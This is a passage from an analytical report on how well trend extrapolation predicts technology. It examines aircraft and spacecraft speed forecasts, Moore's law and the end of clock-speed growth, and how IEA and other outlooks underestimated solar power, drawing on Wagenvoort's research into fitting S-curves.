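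Hetman explains the appeal of the envelope in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group. A forecast for propeller aircraft alone would stop at the limit of propellers, whereas an envelope allows for successors that nobody has invented yet. Like Kurzweil's chain of paradigms, the envelope depends on those successors arriving on time. Ayres himself held in a later report that breakthroughs do not come at random but that their exact timing is very hard to predict.

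Someone also has to pay for the successor technology, and by the 1950s money was a bigger obstacle to a satellite than knowledge. In March 1948 a technical group advising the US Defense Department concluded that a satellite was clearly feasible, but it recommended waiting because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that justified the cost. Kelly is therefore wrong to suggest that a curve was the only sign that satellites were coming.

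Governments paid for large rockets because they wanted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to another continent. The R-7, which launched Sputnik, was one of these missiles. The International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, strongly influenced the date of the launch. According to NASA's *Vanguard*, the White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite as its contribution to the programme, and the Soviet Union soon announced plans of its own. These announcements were a better reason to expect a satellite in 1957 or 1958 than the history of trains and aeroplanes.

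### Speed records since the 1960s

Hetman's envelope chart, whose time axis ends in 2000, continues from chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and then to interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft. Stine went further and wrote that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this might be too conservative. Every main kind of crewed vehicle stopped getting much faster at some point between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

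| Kind of crewed vehicle | High point | Speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 24,790 mph | May 1969 |
| Rocket plane | X-15 | 4,520 mph | October 1967 |
| Jet aircraft | SR-71 | 2,193 mph | July 1976 |
| Airliner | Concorde | about 1,350 mph | in service 1976–2003 |

Cockburn (1968), in *A New Phase in Aviation?*, noted that aircraft speeds had doubled every decade for more than fifty years. If crewed spacecraft had kept up that rate after Apollo 10, one would have reached about 50,000 mph in 1979. None has come close, so by 2026 the predicted date was off by at least 47 years. Sullivan (1997) quotes the computer scientist Hal Finney, who remarked in a mailing-list discussion that a curve extended from about 1970 would have put people at Jupiter by 2000.

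Most crews since Apollo have gone only to low orbit, which requires a speed of 17,500 mph. A capsule returning from the Moon reaches about 25,000 mph in any decade, because the Earth's gravity largely determines its speed. To go much faster, engineers would have to supply far more energy, since every doubling of speed quadruples the kinetic energy per kilogram.

Uncrewed probes kept getting faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in December 2024, mostly by falling towards the Sun. Defending the trend by switching to probes would mean that the curve no longer measured how fast people can travel.

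Hetman's report forecasts the speed of combat aircraft by fitting a logistic curve to American speeds. The curve levels off at 17,400 mph, on the reasoning that orbital speed is a natural limit. Its parameters give about 2,700 mph for 1970 and 4,600 mph for 1980. The curve passes the SR-71's record speed in 1966, not long after that aircraft first flew, so its timing was about right until then. The fastest jets were still at that speed in 1980, 14 years behind the curve, and by 2026 they were 60 years behind. The X-15 was 13 years ahead of the curve, but it was a research craft that a bomber carried aloft and released.

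The forecaster had taken the speed ceiling from physics, and it was about eight times the speed of the aircraft that air forces went on to use. Friction with the air heats a jet severely above Mach 3, and materials that can withstand the heat are expensive. Missiles and spy satellites also took over some of the jobs for which air forces had wanted faster aircraft.

Airliners then got slower. Around 1960 Romberg, a Boeing engineer, expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. In *Horizon* (1972), a trade-journal column, a Lockheed manager foresaw growing demand for long-range airliners flying at Mach 4, and Aerospace magazine soon discussed hypersonic airliners flying at three times Concorde's speed. Concorde entered service in 1976. If speeds had doubled every decade, its successor would have been flying at 2,700 mph in 1986. No successor came, and after Concorde retired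 in 2003 the fastest airliners again cruised at around 600 mph, close to the speed of a Boeing 747 from 1970.

Cockburn had made a better forecast than the trend by considering what speed was worth. He found that transport efficiency peaked near both Mach 0.8 and Mach 3, so he expected earnings to decide which aircraft airlines flew. He concluded that subsonic aircraft would remain the mainstay for many years and that nobody would soon need hypersonic ones. Both forecasts held, although he also expected growing demand for supersonic flights on long routes. By 1978 a congressional committee was asking whether a second generation of supersonic airliners would justify more public research money, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980).

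### One hit among many forecasts

If the 1953 forecast happened as Stine described it, it was accurate in one respect to within a year, four years ahead. But people seldom repeat his essay's other forecasts from trend curves: that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that commercial fusion power was probably only years away.

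Even a method with no predictive power will produce an accurate date if people use it often enough. Suppose that in 1953 a satellite had seemed equally likely to arrive in any of the next thirty years. A date picked at random from those years would have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling within a year of the actual launch. If each of the seven trend curves in Stine's essay had the same chance of being that accurate, the odds that at least one would succeed would be about even, though real forecasts are not random draws. A reader who hears only about Sputnik cannot take the other six curves into account.

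Kelly's version leaves out the forecast for 1982, though the book he quotes covers it. Broderick (1997) posted that passage online, and in it he calls Stine's curves bogus because they join four or five separate histories. Broderick (1996) reported that when Stine was asked about the failed predictions, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative. Kelly, however, later accepted that the growth had stopped. In The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, he discusses a slide in which George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, projected that people could travel at the speed of light by 2060 if rapid growth resumed, and he bets against it.

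The evidence fits a lucky forecast that people remembered better than a trend that could predict the year. The curve that gives 1957 is not the exponential one, its date coincided with a scientific deadline, and the same method failed badly within a generation. Stine was still right that most informed people expected too little progress. Judith Merril, who reprinted his essay, collected several forecasts from the time. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968, 7 years too late, and a trip to the Moon around 2000, 31 years too late. At about the same time, Stine himself estimated that a person would reach orbit in 1967.

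The best of the forecasts Merril collected came from pooled opinion. In January 1960 *Look* magazine combined the views of well-informed sources and predicted people in orbit by the end of 1961 and a Moon landing between 1967 and 1969. Both predictions were correct. Two governments were already spending heavily on crewed space flight, so the sources could judge actual programmes instead of extrapolating a trend. But Echo, a communications satellite, flew that August, almost three years earlier than the same timetable predicted. The Moon forecast also came sixteen months before President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing by the end of the decade, so its accuracy may also have been partly luck.

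## Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

Crewed vehicles stopped getting faster within 25 years of the Air Force's supposed forecast, but the number of components on a chip has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than sixty years. Moore's law is therefore probably the strongest evidence that exponential trends can predict technology. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many components, mostly transistors, which act as tiny electrical switches. For about thirty years, the number of transistors on a processor, its speed and its energy efficiency all rose together. Around 2005, speed almost stopped rising, while the number of transistors kept growing.

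### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

*Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to look ten years ahead. He based his forecast, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the whole chip. At any time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and noted that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip in 1975.

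This forecast was based on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The first was a single transistor in 1959. Doubling once a year from there gives 64 components in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he never expected the extrapolation to be very precise.

Moore also recalled a panel of industry executives in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but Knowles was right and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

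By 1975 the industry was close to Moore's line and probably a little below it. Semiconductor Digest puts Intel's most advanced memory chip of that year at 32,000 components, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in ten years instead of the predicted ten. Chips would have reached 65,000 components one year late if yearly doubling had continued, but at the slower rate that followed, they were two years late. That is an excellent result for a forecast of a thousandfold increase over ten years.

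Whether the forecast was right depends on which chips count, though. The chip Moore himself used for 1975 was a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), which Intel gave up after its first product because radiation from the packaging corrupted the stored data. Most processors, the chips that carry out programs, had fewer than 10,000 transistors in the mid-1970s. The Motorola 68000, a processor with 68,000 transistors, came out in 1979, four years after the forecast date.

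Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke the growth down into its causes. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these account for a factor of 640 out of the total 65,000, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less space on the chip. CCD memories packed components so tightly that little space was left to save, so he expected this source of growth to run out and the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

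Moore had predicted a change in the growth rate by analyzing its causes, which he could not have done by extending the past trend line. His figure of two years was rough, since a factor of 640 in sixteen years is a doubling every 21 months. Moore later said he had rounded the share of growth due to cleverness up to half for simplicity.

Moore correctly predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years, but he got the date of the change wrong. Intel was developing larger charge-coupled device (CCD) memories, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for another five years. "I knew too much," he wrote later. When CCDs failed, the rate slowed immediately. By 1980 his curve had doubled five times, compared with two and a half doublings at the slower rate. He was therefore almost six times too high for 1980 and predicted every later level about five years too early.

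Moore's graph also looked straighter than the history behind it. Mollick (2006), a management researcher at MIT, noticed that it shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the greatest complexity then possible. He wanted to show what manufacturers could do, so leaving out simpler chips made sense, but later writers copied the graph as if it showed uninterrupted growth.

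### Transistor counts since 1975

Moore's revised forecast covered only the next ten years, but people have extended the two-year rate ever since. The table compares later chips with a line that starts at the 6,000 transistors of the Intel 8080, a leading processor of 1974, and doubles every two years. Dates are rounded to the nearest year.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Year on the line | Years late |
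|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 1985 | 0 |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 1992 | 1 |
| Pentium III (first version) | 1999 | 9.5 million | 1995 | 4 |
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 2000 | 0 |
| Core i7 (four cores) | 2008 | 731 million | 2008 | 0 |
| Core i7 (eight cores) | 2014 | 2.6 billion | 2011 | 3 |
| Nvidia GB202 | 2025 | 92.2 billion | 2022 | 3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 2025 | 1 |

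From the 8080 to Rubin, the transistor count doubled about every 2.02 years. No other forecast in this field has held as well as Moore's law for half a century, but its predicted dates were often off by more than a year.

The choice of starting point can shift the predicted dates by about as much as the errors in the table. Starting the line from the MOS 6502, another popular processor of 1975, would make every predicted date nearly two years later. Starting it from the 65,000 components that Moore had forecast for 1975 would make the dates six years earlier, because memory chips held far more components than processors did.

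The definition of a chip matters even more. Rubin, a graphics processor for data centres, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) explains that it consists of two connected pieces of silicon, each about as large as manufacturers can make. Counting only one piece, with half the transistors, would put Rubin two to three years behind the line. In 2020, the American company Cerebras turned nearly a whole wafer into one processor with 2.6 trillion transistors, which was eleven years ahead of the line.

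Much of the growth in transistor count since 1974 has come from using more silicon. The 8080 measured 20 square millimetres, while the two main pieces of Rubin total about 1,600, an 80-fold increase. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose roughly 700,000-fold, doubling every 2.7 years. Someone who expected density to double every two years would have predicted Rubin's density for 2013. Each piece is now at the size limit, so designers who want more area have to join more pieces together.

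Two Intel chief executives have also described a slowdown. Brian Krzanich said in 2015 that the doubling time was closer to two and a half years than two, and Pat Gelsinger said in 2023 that it was closer to three.

Forecasts of when the trend would end have a mixed record. According to Mollick, engineers expected photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive replacements. Manufacturers still use photolithography. Between 2012 and 2016, several forecasters, including Moore, expected the law to end by about 2025. They were wrong if the law is measured by the transistor counts of the largest products, but transistor density had stopped doubling every two years well before then.

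### Why smaller transistors ran faster

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster with the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for doing this, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

Suppose engineers reduce every length in a transistor to 0.7 of its old value, the usual step from one generation of chips to the next. Each transistor then takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. They also cut the voltage to 0.7 of its old value, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. The smaller transistor has 0.7 of the old capacitance, so it needs less charge for each volt. It can switch in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.

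The power a transistor uses for switching depends on its capacitance C, its voltage V and the clock frequency f:

power per transistor ∝ C · V² · f

Each shrink multiplies a transistor's power by 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half. Its area also halves, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation therefore gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, without making the chip any hotter.

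The calculation ignores leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. When engineers lower a chip's supply voltage, they also have to lower the voltage at which its transistors switch on, or the transistors become slow. But leakage rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the switch-on voltage drops. Leakage hardly mattered for decades, but after enough generations of chips it became a large part of the power a chip used.

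Current also began to leak through the insulation inside each transistor. Moore described chips then entering production whose insulating layer was only a couple of molecules thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. A new insulating material cut this leakage more than a hundredfold in Intel's experiments, but it did not stop current from leaking through transistors that were switched off.

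Around 2005 engineers had to stop lowering the voltage at the old rate. If the voltage stays the same, one shrink multiplies a transistor's switching power by 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (clock speed), which is about 1. The transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. To keep heat per square millimetre constant, designers would have to slow the clock by 30 percent instead of speeding it up by 40 percent.

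### Clock speeds, forecast and actual

The Intel 486 ran at 25 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1989, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second) in 2004. Clock speed doubled about every two years over that period. Shrinking transistors alone would have doubled it only once every two chip generations. Designers got much of the remaining increase by dividing each instruction into shorter steps.

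The semiconductor industry publishes roadmaps of the improvements its members expect and need. The 2001 edition included a forecast of clock speeds.

| Year | Roadmap of 2001 | Fastest new Intel desktop processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | about 3 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | just under 4 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | just over 4 GHz |

The roadmap was almost exactly right three years ahead. Nine years ahead it was too high by a factor of three, and fifteen years ahead by a factor of about seven. In 2024 AMD's fastest desktop processors reached only 5.7 GHz, roughly what the roadmap had forecast for 2006. IBM had sold 5.5 GHz mainframe processors in 2012, but even those were six years behind the roadmap.

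Intel was more optimistic than the roadmap. When it launched the Pentium 4 at up to 1.5 GHz in 2000, it expected the design to eventually reach about 10 GHz. In 2002 Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said the company was on track for 30 GHz devices by 2010. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004.

Engineers had foreseen the obstacle. Gelsinger had warned in 2001 that chips on their current path would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. eWEEK reported that Moore told a conference of chip designers in 2003 that leakage was rising with the number of transistors, and that "no exponential is forever". But engineers had solved many earlier problems, and they could not tell in advance whether someone would solve this one.

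### One trend held and the others broke

Several measures of progress in chips had been improving at similar rates for decades, and then separated:

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a leading chip | 2.0 years (1974–2008) | 2.0 years (2008–2026) |
| Clock speed | 2.1 years (1989–2004) | 34 years (2004–2024) |
| Performance of a single core | 1.7 years (1986–2003) | 10 years (2011–2018) |
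| Computations per unit of energy | 1.6 years (1950s–2000) | 2.6 years (after 2000) |

A core is the part of a processor that carries out one sequence of instructions. A forecaster who extended the trend in single-core performance from 2003 would have expected chips to reach in 2008 the level they actually reached in 2018. A forecaster who extended the transistor trend from 2003 would have stayed within about three years of the actual dates throughout. The two trends looked equally trustworthy in 2003, and both forecasters could have said they were relying on Moore's law.

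People often quote Moore's law as a doubling of performance every eighteen months. That version comes from David House, an Intel executive who combined the two-year doubling of transistor counts with the speed gained by making transistors smaller. His version failed when Dennard scaling ended, although transistor counts kept doubling.

Chip designers used the extra transistors to add cores. More cores help only when programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time, which is easy for graphics and hard for many other programs. When a task divides well, performance can rise faster than the number of transistors. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) lists 208 billion transistors for Blackwell, Rubin's predecessor. Rubin therefore has about 60 percent more, but SiliconANGLE reports that it does up to five times as many low-precision calculations per second. Ordinary users could see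 no gain at all. In one comparison, Microsoft Office 2007 on a typical 2007 computer took twice as long to do the same task as Office 2000 on a computer from 2000.

Energy efficiency slowed less abruptly than clock speed. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, found that the number of computations per joule of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. An exponential curve explained more than 98 percent of the variation, but this close fit did not indicate that the rate was about to change. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time after 2000 had been 2.6 years. A forecaster in 2000 who used the old rate would have predicted an 83-fold gain by 2010, but at the slower rate that gain would have taken until late 2016.

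The cost of a transistor is harder to track. Moore wrote that his law was really about economics. Finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area roughly halved the price of each. By 2004 the average transistor cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar. The newest chips cost more to process per unit of area, and industry analysts disagree about how far the cost per transistor has fallen since about 2012. American computer equipment got cheaper by 16 percent a year between 1959 and 2009 but by only 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2013, according to official price figures that adjust for quality. These figures cover whole computers, so they are only indirect evidence about transistors. Still, Moore originally forecast the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each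 component, and the transistor count of the largest chip Nvidia can build does not measure that.

Moore knew how easily a related trend, the growth of wafers, could fail. In 1975 he noted that wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips on them, and he expected this to continue. A colleague at Intel later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The largest in use today are about 12 inches (300 millimetres) across. In 2006 Moore expected the next size to be 450 millimetres, but the industry has not adopted it.

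### A schedule or a property of the technology?

Moore's own history of the industry largely supports Randy Isaac's view that the law is a set of industry goals. Moore wrote that chip makers did not at first analyse how fast they were shrinking components. Once they saw the pattern, they deliberately tried to continue it, and the industry's roadmap made a new generation every three years a formal goal. A company that fell behind had higher costs and slower products, so companies began to bring out new generations every two years to get ahead of their competitors, which made progress faster than the forecast.

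Mollick thinks competition forced chipmakers to keep pace even before there was a roadmap. In the late 1970s American firms tried ambitious new designs for the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits, and most of them ran late. He argues that in earlier years the whole generation of chips would have been delayed. But Japanese firms, which had caught up with the help of a government research programme, upgraded their older designs instead. They reached the market almost two years before the Americans and took most of it. After that, any firm that delayed could expect a foreign rival to take its customers. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

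Staying on schedule became more expensive. Under Rock's law, a common rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and by 2015 a new one could cost $14 billion. Some evidence suggests that costs grew more slowly than this from the late 1990s. Moore nevertheless reported in 2006 that the price of most kinds of chip-making equipment was rising exponentially, and that capital costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue. Costs cannot outgrow revenue forever, so predicting when chips will reach a given transistor count also means predicting how much companies will be willing to spend.

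The opposing view is that the regularity comes from the technology itself. Shrinking a transistor made it cheaper, faster and more efficient at once, so engineers had a reason to keep shrinking it and didn't have to choose between those goals. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Mollick quotes, complained that scholars had often assumed a natural path of this kind without studying what caused it, but there is some evidence for such a path. The number of components on a chip was already doubling regularly in the early 1960s, when nobody was planning around Moore's law. Koomey's efficiency trend began with vacuum tubes, decades before the roadmap. And although the roadmap's organisers stopped centring it on Moore's law in 2016, the largest chips have since stayed within a few years of the trend line.

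The clock-speed forecast is the best evidence that planning alone was not enough to sustain a trend. The industry's roadmap set targets for both transistor density and clock speed, and companies had strong commercial reasons to meet both. They kept adding transistors, but leakage and heat prevented them from continuing to raise clock speeds. The technology determined which improvements were possible, while the roadmap and competition probably made their timing more regular.

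The explanations have different implications for trends that nobody coordinates. If the technology makes a trend regular, a forecaster can trust a similar trend elsewhere as long as one repeatable step keeps improving the product and is still far from its physical limit. If the regularity comes from a shared schedule, it is weak evidence about industries without one. Companies that miss a scheduled target try to catch up, so delays tend to be temporary. Without a schedule, nobody has a particular reason to return to the old trend line, and each delay or breakthrough shifts all the later dates, as in a random walk with drift.

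The cost data fit neither explanation neatly. DNA sequencing had no industry-wide timetable for new generations of machines, and its cost fell very irregularly. But the cost trend for geothermal electricity gave dates about as precise as those for transistors, although its producers had nothing like the chip industry's roadmap. Memory chips were central to that roadmap, yet their cost data were noisier than those for transistors or geothermal electricity.

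## Solar power and estimates of where growth levels off

Engineers warned that heat would stop clock speeds from rising, but could not say in which year. The limit on solar power is vaguer. The world's solar capacity has doubled every two to three years for decades, and everyone agrees that this must end, if only because demand for electricity is finite. They disagree about when it will end and whether the data so far can be used to predict the date.

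### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes a World Energy Outlook every autumn. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has for years plotted each edition's projection of new solar installations against what companies then built. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each edition started from the latest actual figure and held yearly additions at about that level. The next edition then did the same from a higher starting point.

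In the 2018 edition's main scenario, annual solar additions fell to 90 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Companies were already installing about 100 GW a year then. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* points out that commercial forecasters' estimates were also too low.

| Outlook | Expected solar additions | What companies built |
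|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2018 | falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | about 135 GW in 2020 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW in 2021 | about 175 GW in 2021 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | at most 125 GW a year through 2024 | at least 450 GW in 2024 |

An outlook that forecasts flat or falling additions of solar capacity places the inflection point at about its date of publication. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so such an outlook in 2018 would have implied a ceiling of about 1 terawatt (TW, a thousand gigawatts). The world passed that total in 2022.

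The error is large when converted into years. If annual additions had fallen steadily from 100 GW in 2018 to 90 GW in 2035, the world's total solar capacity would have grown from about 500 GW to 2.2 TW by the end of 2036. It reached 2.2 TW at the end of 2024, twelve years earlier.

The agency replies that the scenarios in its outlook are not forecasts. The main scenario in 2018 was a calculation of what would follow from policies that governments had adopted or announced, so a subsidy added later does not prove it wrong. This is a fair answer, but it also means that the scenario is not a sound basis for predicting dates.

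This defence is weaker for the agency's yearly renewables report, which the IEA itself calls a forecast in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* found that the 2022 report forecast 28 percent more new renewable capacity than the 2021 report and 76 percent more than the 2020 report. These figures cover all renewables, not only solar.

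A study of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar were far too low. The highest solar projection in those outlooks was 15.5 TW in 2050, in a scenario that cuts net emissions to zero. The agency has since raised its net-zero figure to 24.2 TW.

In 2025 the agency lowered its forecast to nearly 600 GW of new solar that year and slightly less in each of the next few years, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives averages of 540 to 650 GW a year up to 2035 for the two scenarios in that autumn's outlook. The agency is again forecasting roughly constant annual additions, and this time it may be right. A forecaster who predicts every year that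 growth is about to stop will eventually be correct, so the agency's past errors are not evidence that growth will continue.

### Two curves that agree so far

Such outlooks are harder to judge because the data don't show where the ceiling is. For example, two logistic curves of the form given at the start of this report both pass through 0.18 TW at the end of 2014 and 2.2 TW at the end of 2024, roughly the world's solar capacity on those dates. The first has a ceiling of 10 TW and an initial doubling time of 2.54 years, and the second has a ceiling of 40 TW and an initial doubling time of 2.71 years.

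Between 2014 and 2024 the two curves are never more than 6 percent apart, because the slightly faster start of the first makes up for its lower ceiling. After that they separate:

| Threshold | Date with a ceiling of 10 TW | Date with a ceiling of 40 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 TW | August 2029 | July 2028 |
| 9 TW | September 2037 | April 2031 |
| 20 TW | never | February 2036 |

A forecaster who picked the wrong curve would miss the date for 5 TW by about a year and the date for 9 TW by more than six years.

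The current growth rate is also not enough to tell which curve solar is following. At the end of 2024, the first curve is growing by about 24 percent a year and the second by 27 percent. The long-run standard deviation of solar's annual growth rate is nearly 20 percentage points, so a 3-point gap would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation.

That measure of noise comes from *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis that Farmer and Lafond helped to supervise. Wagenvoort did a similar exercise with the 24.2 TW in the agency's net-zero scenario for 2050. His model reaches that level in 2049 with a ceiling of 26 TW, and in 2039 with a ceiling of 40 TW.

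### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Forecasters often guess too low when they estimate the ceiling where growth will level off. If early data only made the ceiling uncertain, they should guess too high about as often as too low. Wagenvoort tested whether the fitting method might be responsible for the low guesses.

He used a standard technique that starts with a guess at the ceiling. For each year, the forecaster divides that year's level by the gap between it and the ceiling. If the guess is right, the logarithm of this ratio rises in a straight line, apart from noise. A computer tries many ceilings and keeps the one whose points lie closest to a straight line.

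Wagenvoort generated artificial data from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and added moderate random noise. The curve doubled about every 2.3 years at first. He applied the fitting method to 50 yearly observations ending between 1 and 95 percent of the ceiling, and repeated this 10,000 times for each end point.

When the data ended at 5 percent of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40 percent of the true value, and half of all estimates lay between 20 and 55 percent. The median estimate put the inflection point seven years away, but it was ten years away. A typical forecast followed the true curve up to about 20 percent of the ceiling and then fell below it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve.

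The estimates of the initial growth rate were about right throughout, because the slope of the early data is enough to determine it. Wagenvoort suggests that this combination may help explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

Another common method fits the curve directly to the levels. With the same data, its median estimate was better, at 70 percent of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from one-fifth to twenty times the true ceiling.

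Wagenvoort calls the bias a fundamental property of fitting S-curves to incomplete data, but its size varied in his own tests. The estimates were almost unbiased when he made the noise proportional to the level and kept it small, and the bias returned only when he increased the noise. With a different S-curve, the Gompertz curve, the bias disappeared by the time 20 percent of the curve was visible. How far the estimates fall short therefore depends on the kind of noise in the data, which a forecaster rarely knows.

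His correction relies on the estimated growth rate and noise, which are the reliable parts of the fit. He uses them to simulate many curves with a known ceiling, then fits each curve in the usual way to see how far too low the estimates tend to be at that stage of growth. If they average 40 percent of the true ceiling, he divides the original estimate by 0.4. In the simulations, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, but half of the estimates were still below 60 percent or above 125 percent of it.

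Wagenvoort's corrected curve for solar reaches about 9 TW in 2030, nearly five times the 2024 level by his count of capacity. The agency's 2025 forecast implies a little under 6 TW. But the solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction works less well with that much noise. He presents the figure as an illustration of the method.

### The shape of 120 growth paths

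A forecaster who cannot estimate a technology's ceiling from its own data may learn something from technologies that have already levelled off. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 data series and kept 120 that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling. They range from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones.

He compared them with a family of curves in which growth slows as follows:

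yearly growth rate = g · (1 − (N/K)^β)

Here g is the initial growth rate, N the current level and K the ceiling. With β equal to 1, this is the logistic curve. A value of about 2/3 best fit the 120 paths, which makes growth slow earlier. At 10 percent of the ceiling, a logistic curve has lost 10 percent of its initial growth rate, while the fitted curve has lost 22 percent. Additions peak at 46 percent of the ceiling instead of 50. The fitted curve also approaches the ceiling more gradually, taking about 14 percent longer to go from half the ceiling to 90 percent than from 10 percent to half.

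After Wagenvoort rescaled each path to the same ceiling, speed and starting date, this single shape explained 93 percent of the variation across very different technologies. But he could rescale the paths only because he knew how they ended. A forecaster doesn't know the ceiling, which differs for each technology. The sample also includes only technologies that grew to maturity, not those that failed early.

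Wagenvoort and colleagues report in the paper based on this work that hindcasts were usually within a factor of two, even when they started from 5 percent of the ceiling and extended decades ahead. In the thesis, Wagenvoort also tested predicted dates by giving the model each technology's ceiling, estimated from the full series, and predicting when the technology would reach various shares of it. The table shows the median error in years. The predicted date was too late in every case.

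| Data available up to | Technologies | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of ceiling | 56 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| 10% of ceiling | 86 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Early and late errors partly cancel in these medians, so the typical miss was at least this large. The model's 90 percent ranges for the halfway date were also too narrow. With data up to 10 percent of the ceiling, they contained the true year 45 percent of the time. Wagenvoort widened the ranges to correct for overconfidence, which raised the share to 76 percent. Even knowing the ceiling in advance would not have made a forecast accurate to the year.

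### Do technologies grow exponentially at first?

All of this assumes that the early part of the curve is exponential. Wagenvoort tested this assumption on the 120 paths and 11 further energy series. For each one, he checked whether the yearly growth rate rose or fell during the first 10 percent of growth.

He found no statistically significant change in the growth rate in 89 percent of the series. The other 15 did show a significant change, and the rate fell in all but one of them. Cars, sewing machines and telephones, for example, grew very fast while below half a percent of their ceiling and then grew at a steadier rate. When he left out that first half percent, most of the 15 no longer showed a significant change.

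This supports using exponential trends for young technologies, but less firmly than the 89 percent might suggest, because some of the series had only five or six early-stage observations, and a test on so few points will miss all but the largest changes. A forecaster who starts from the first sales of a new product also risks extending a growth rate that is about to drop.

### Solar power in 2050

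Wagenvoort bases his solar forecast on solar's own history and what he learned from the other technologies. The forecast covers useful energy, which is what remains after losses in the grid and in appliances. Solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh) of useful energy in 2024, and one PWh is a trillion kilowatt-hours. His median for 2050 is about 80 PWh a year, roughly as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources, and his 90 percent range is 13–470 PWh. In a later version of the paper, Wagenvoort and colleagues narrowed the range to 18–290 PWh, with a median of about 85.

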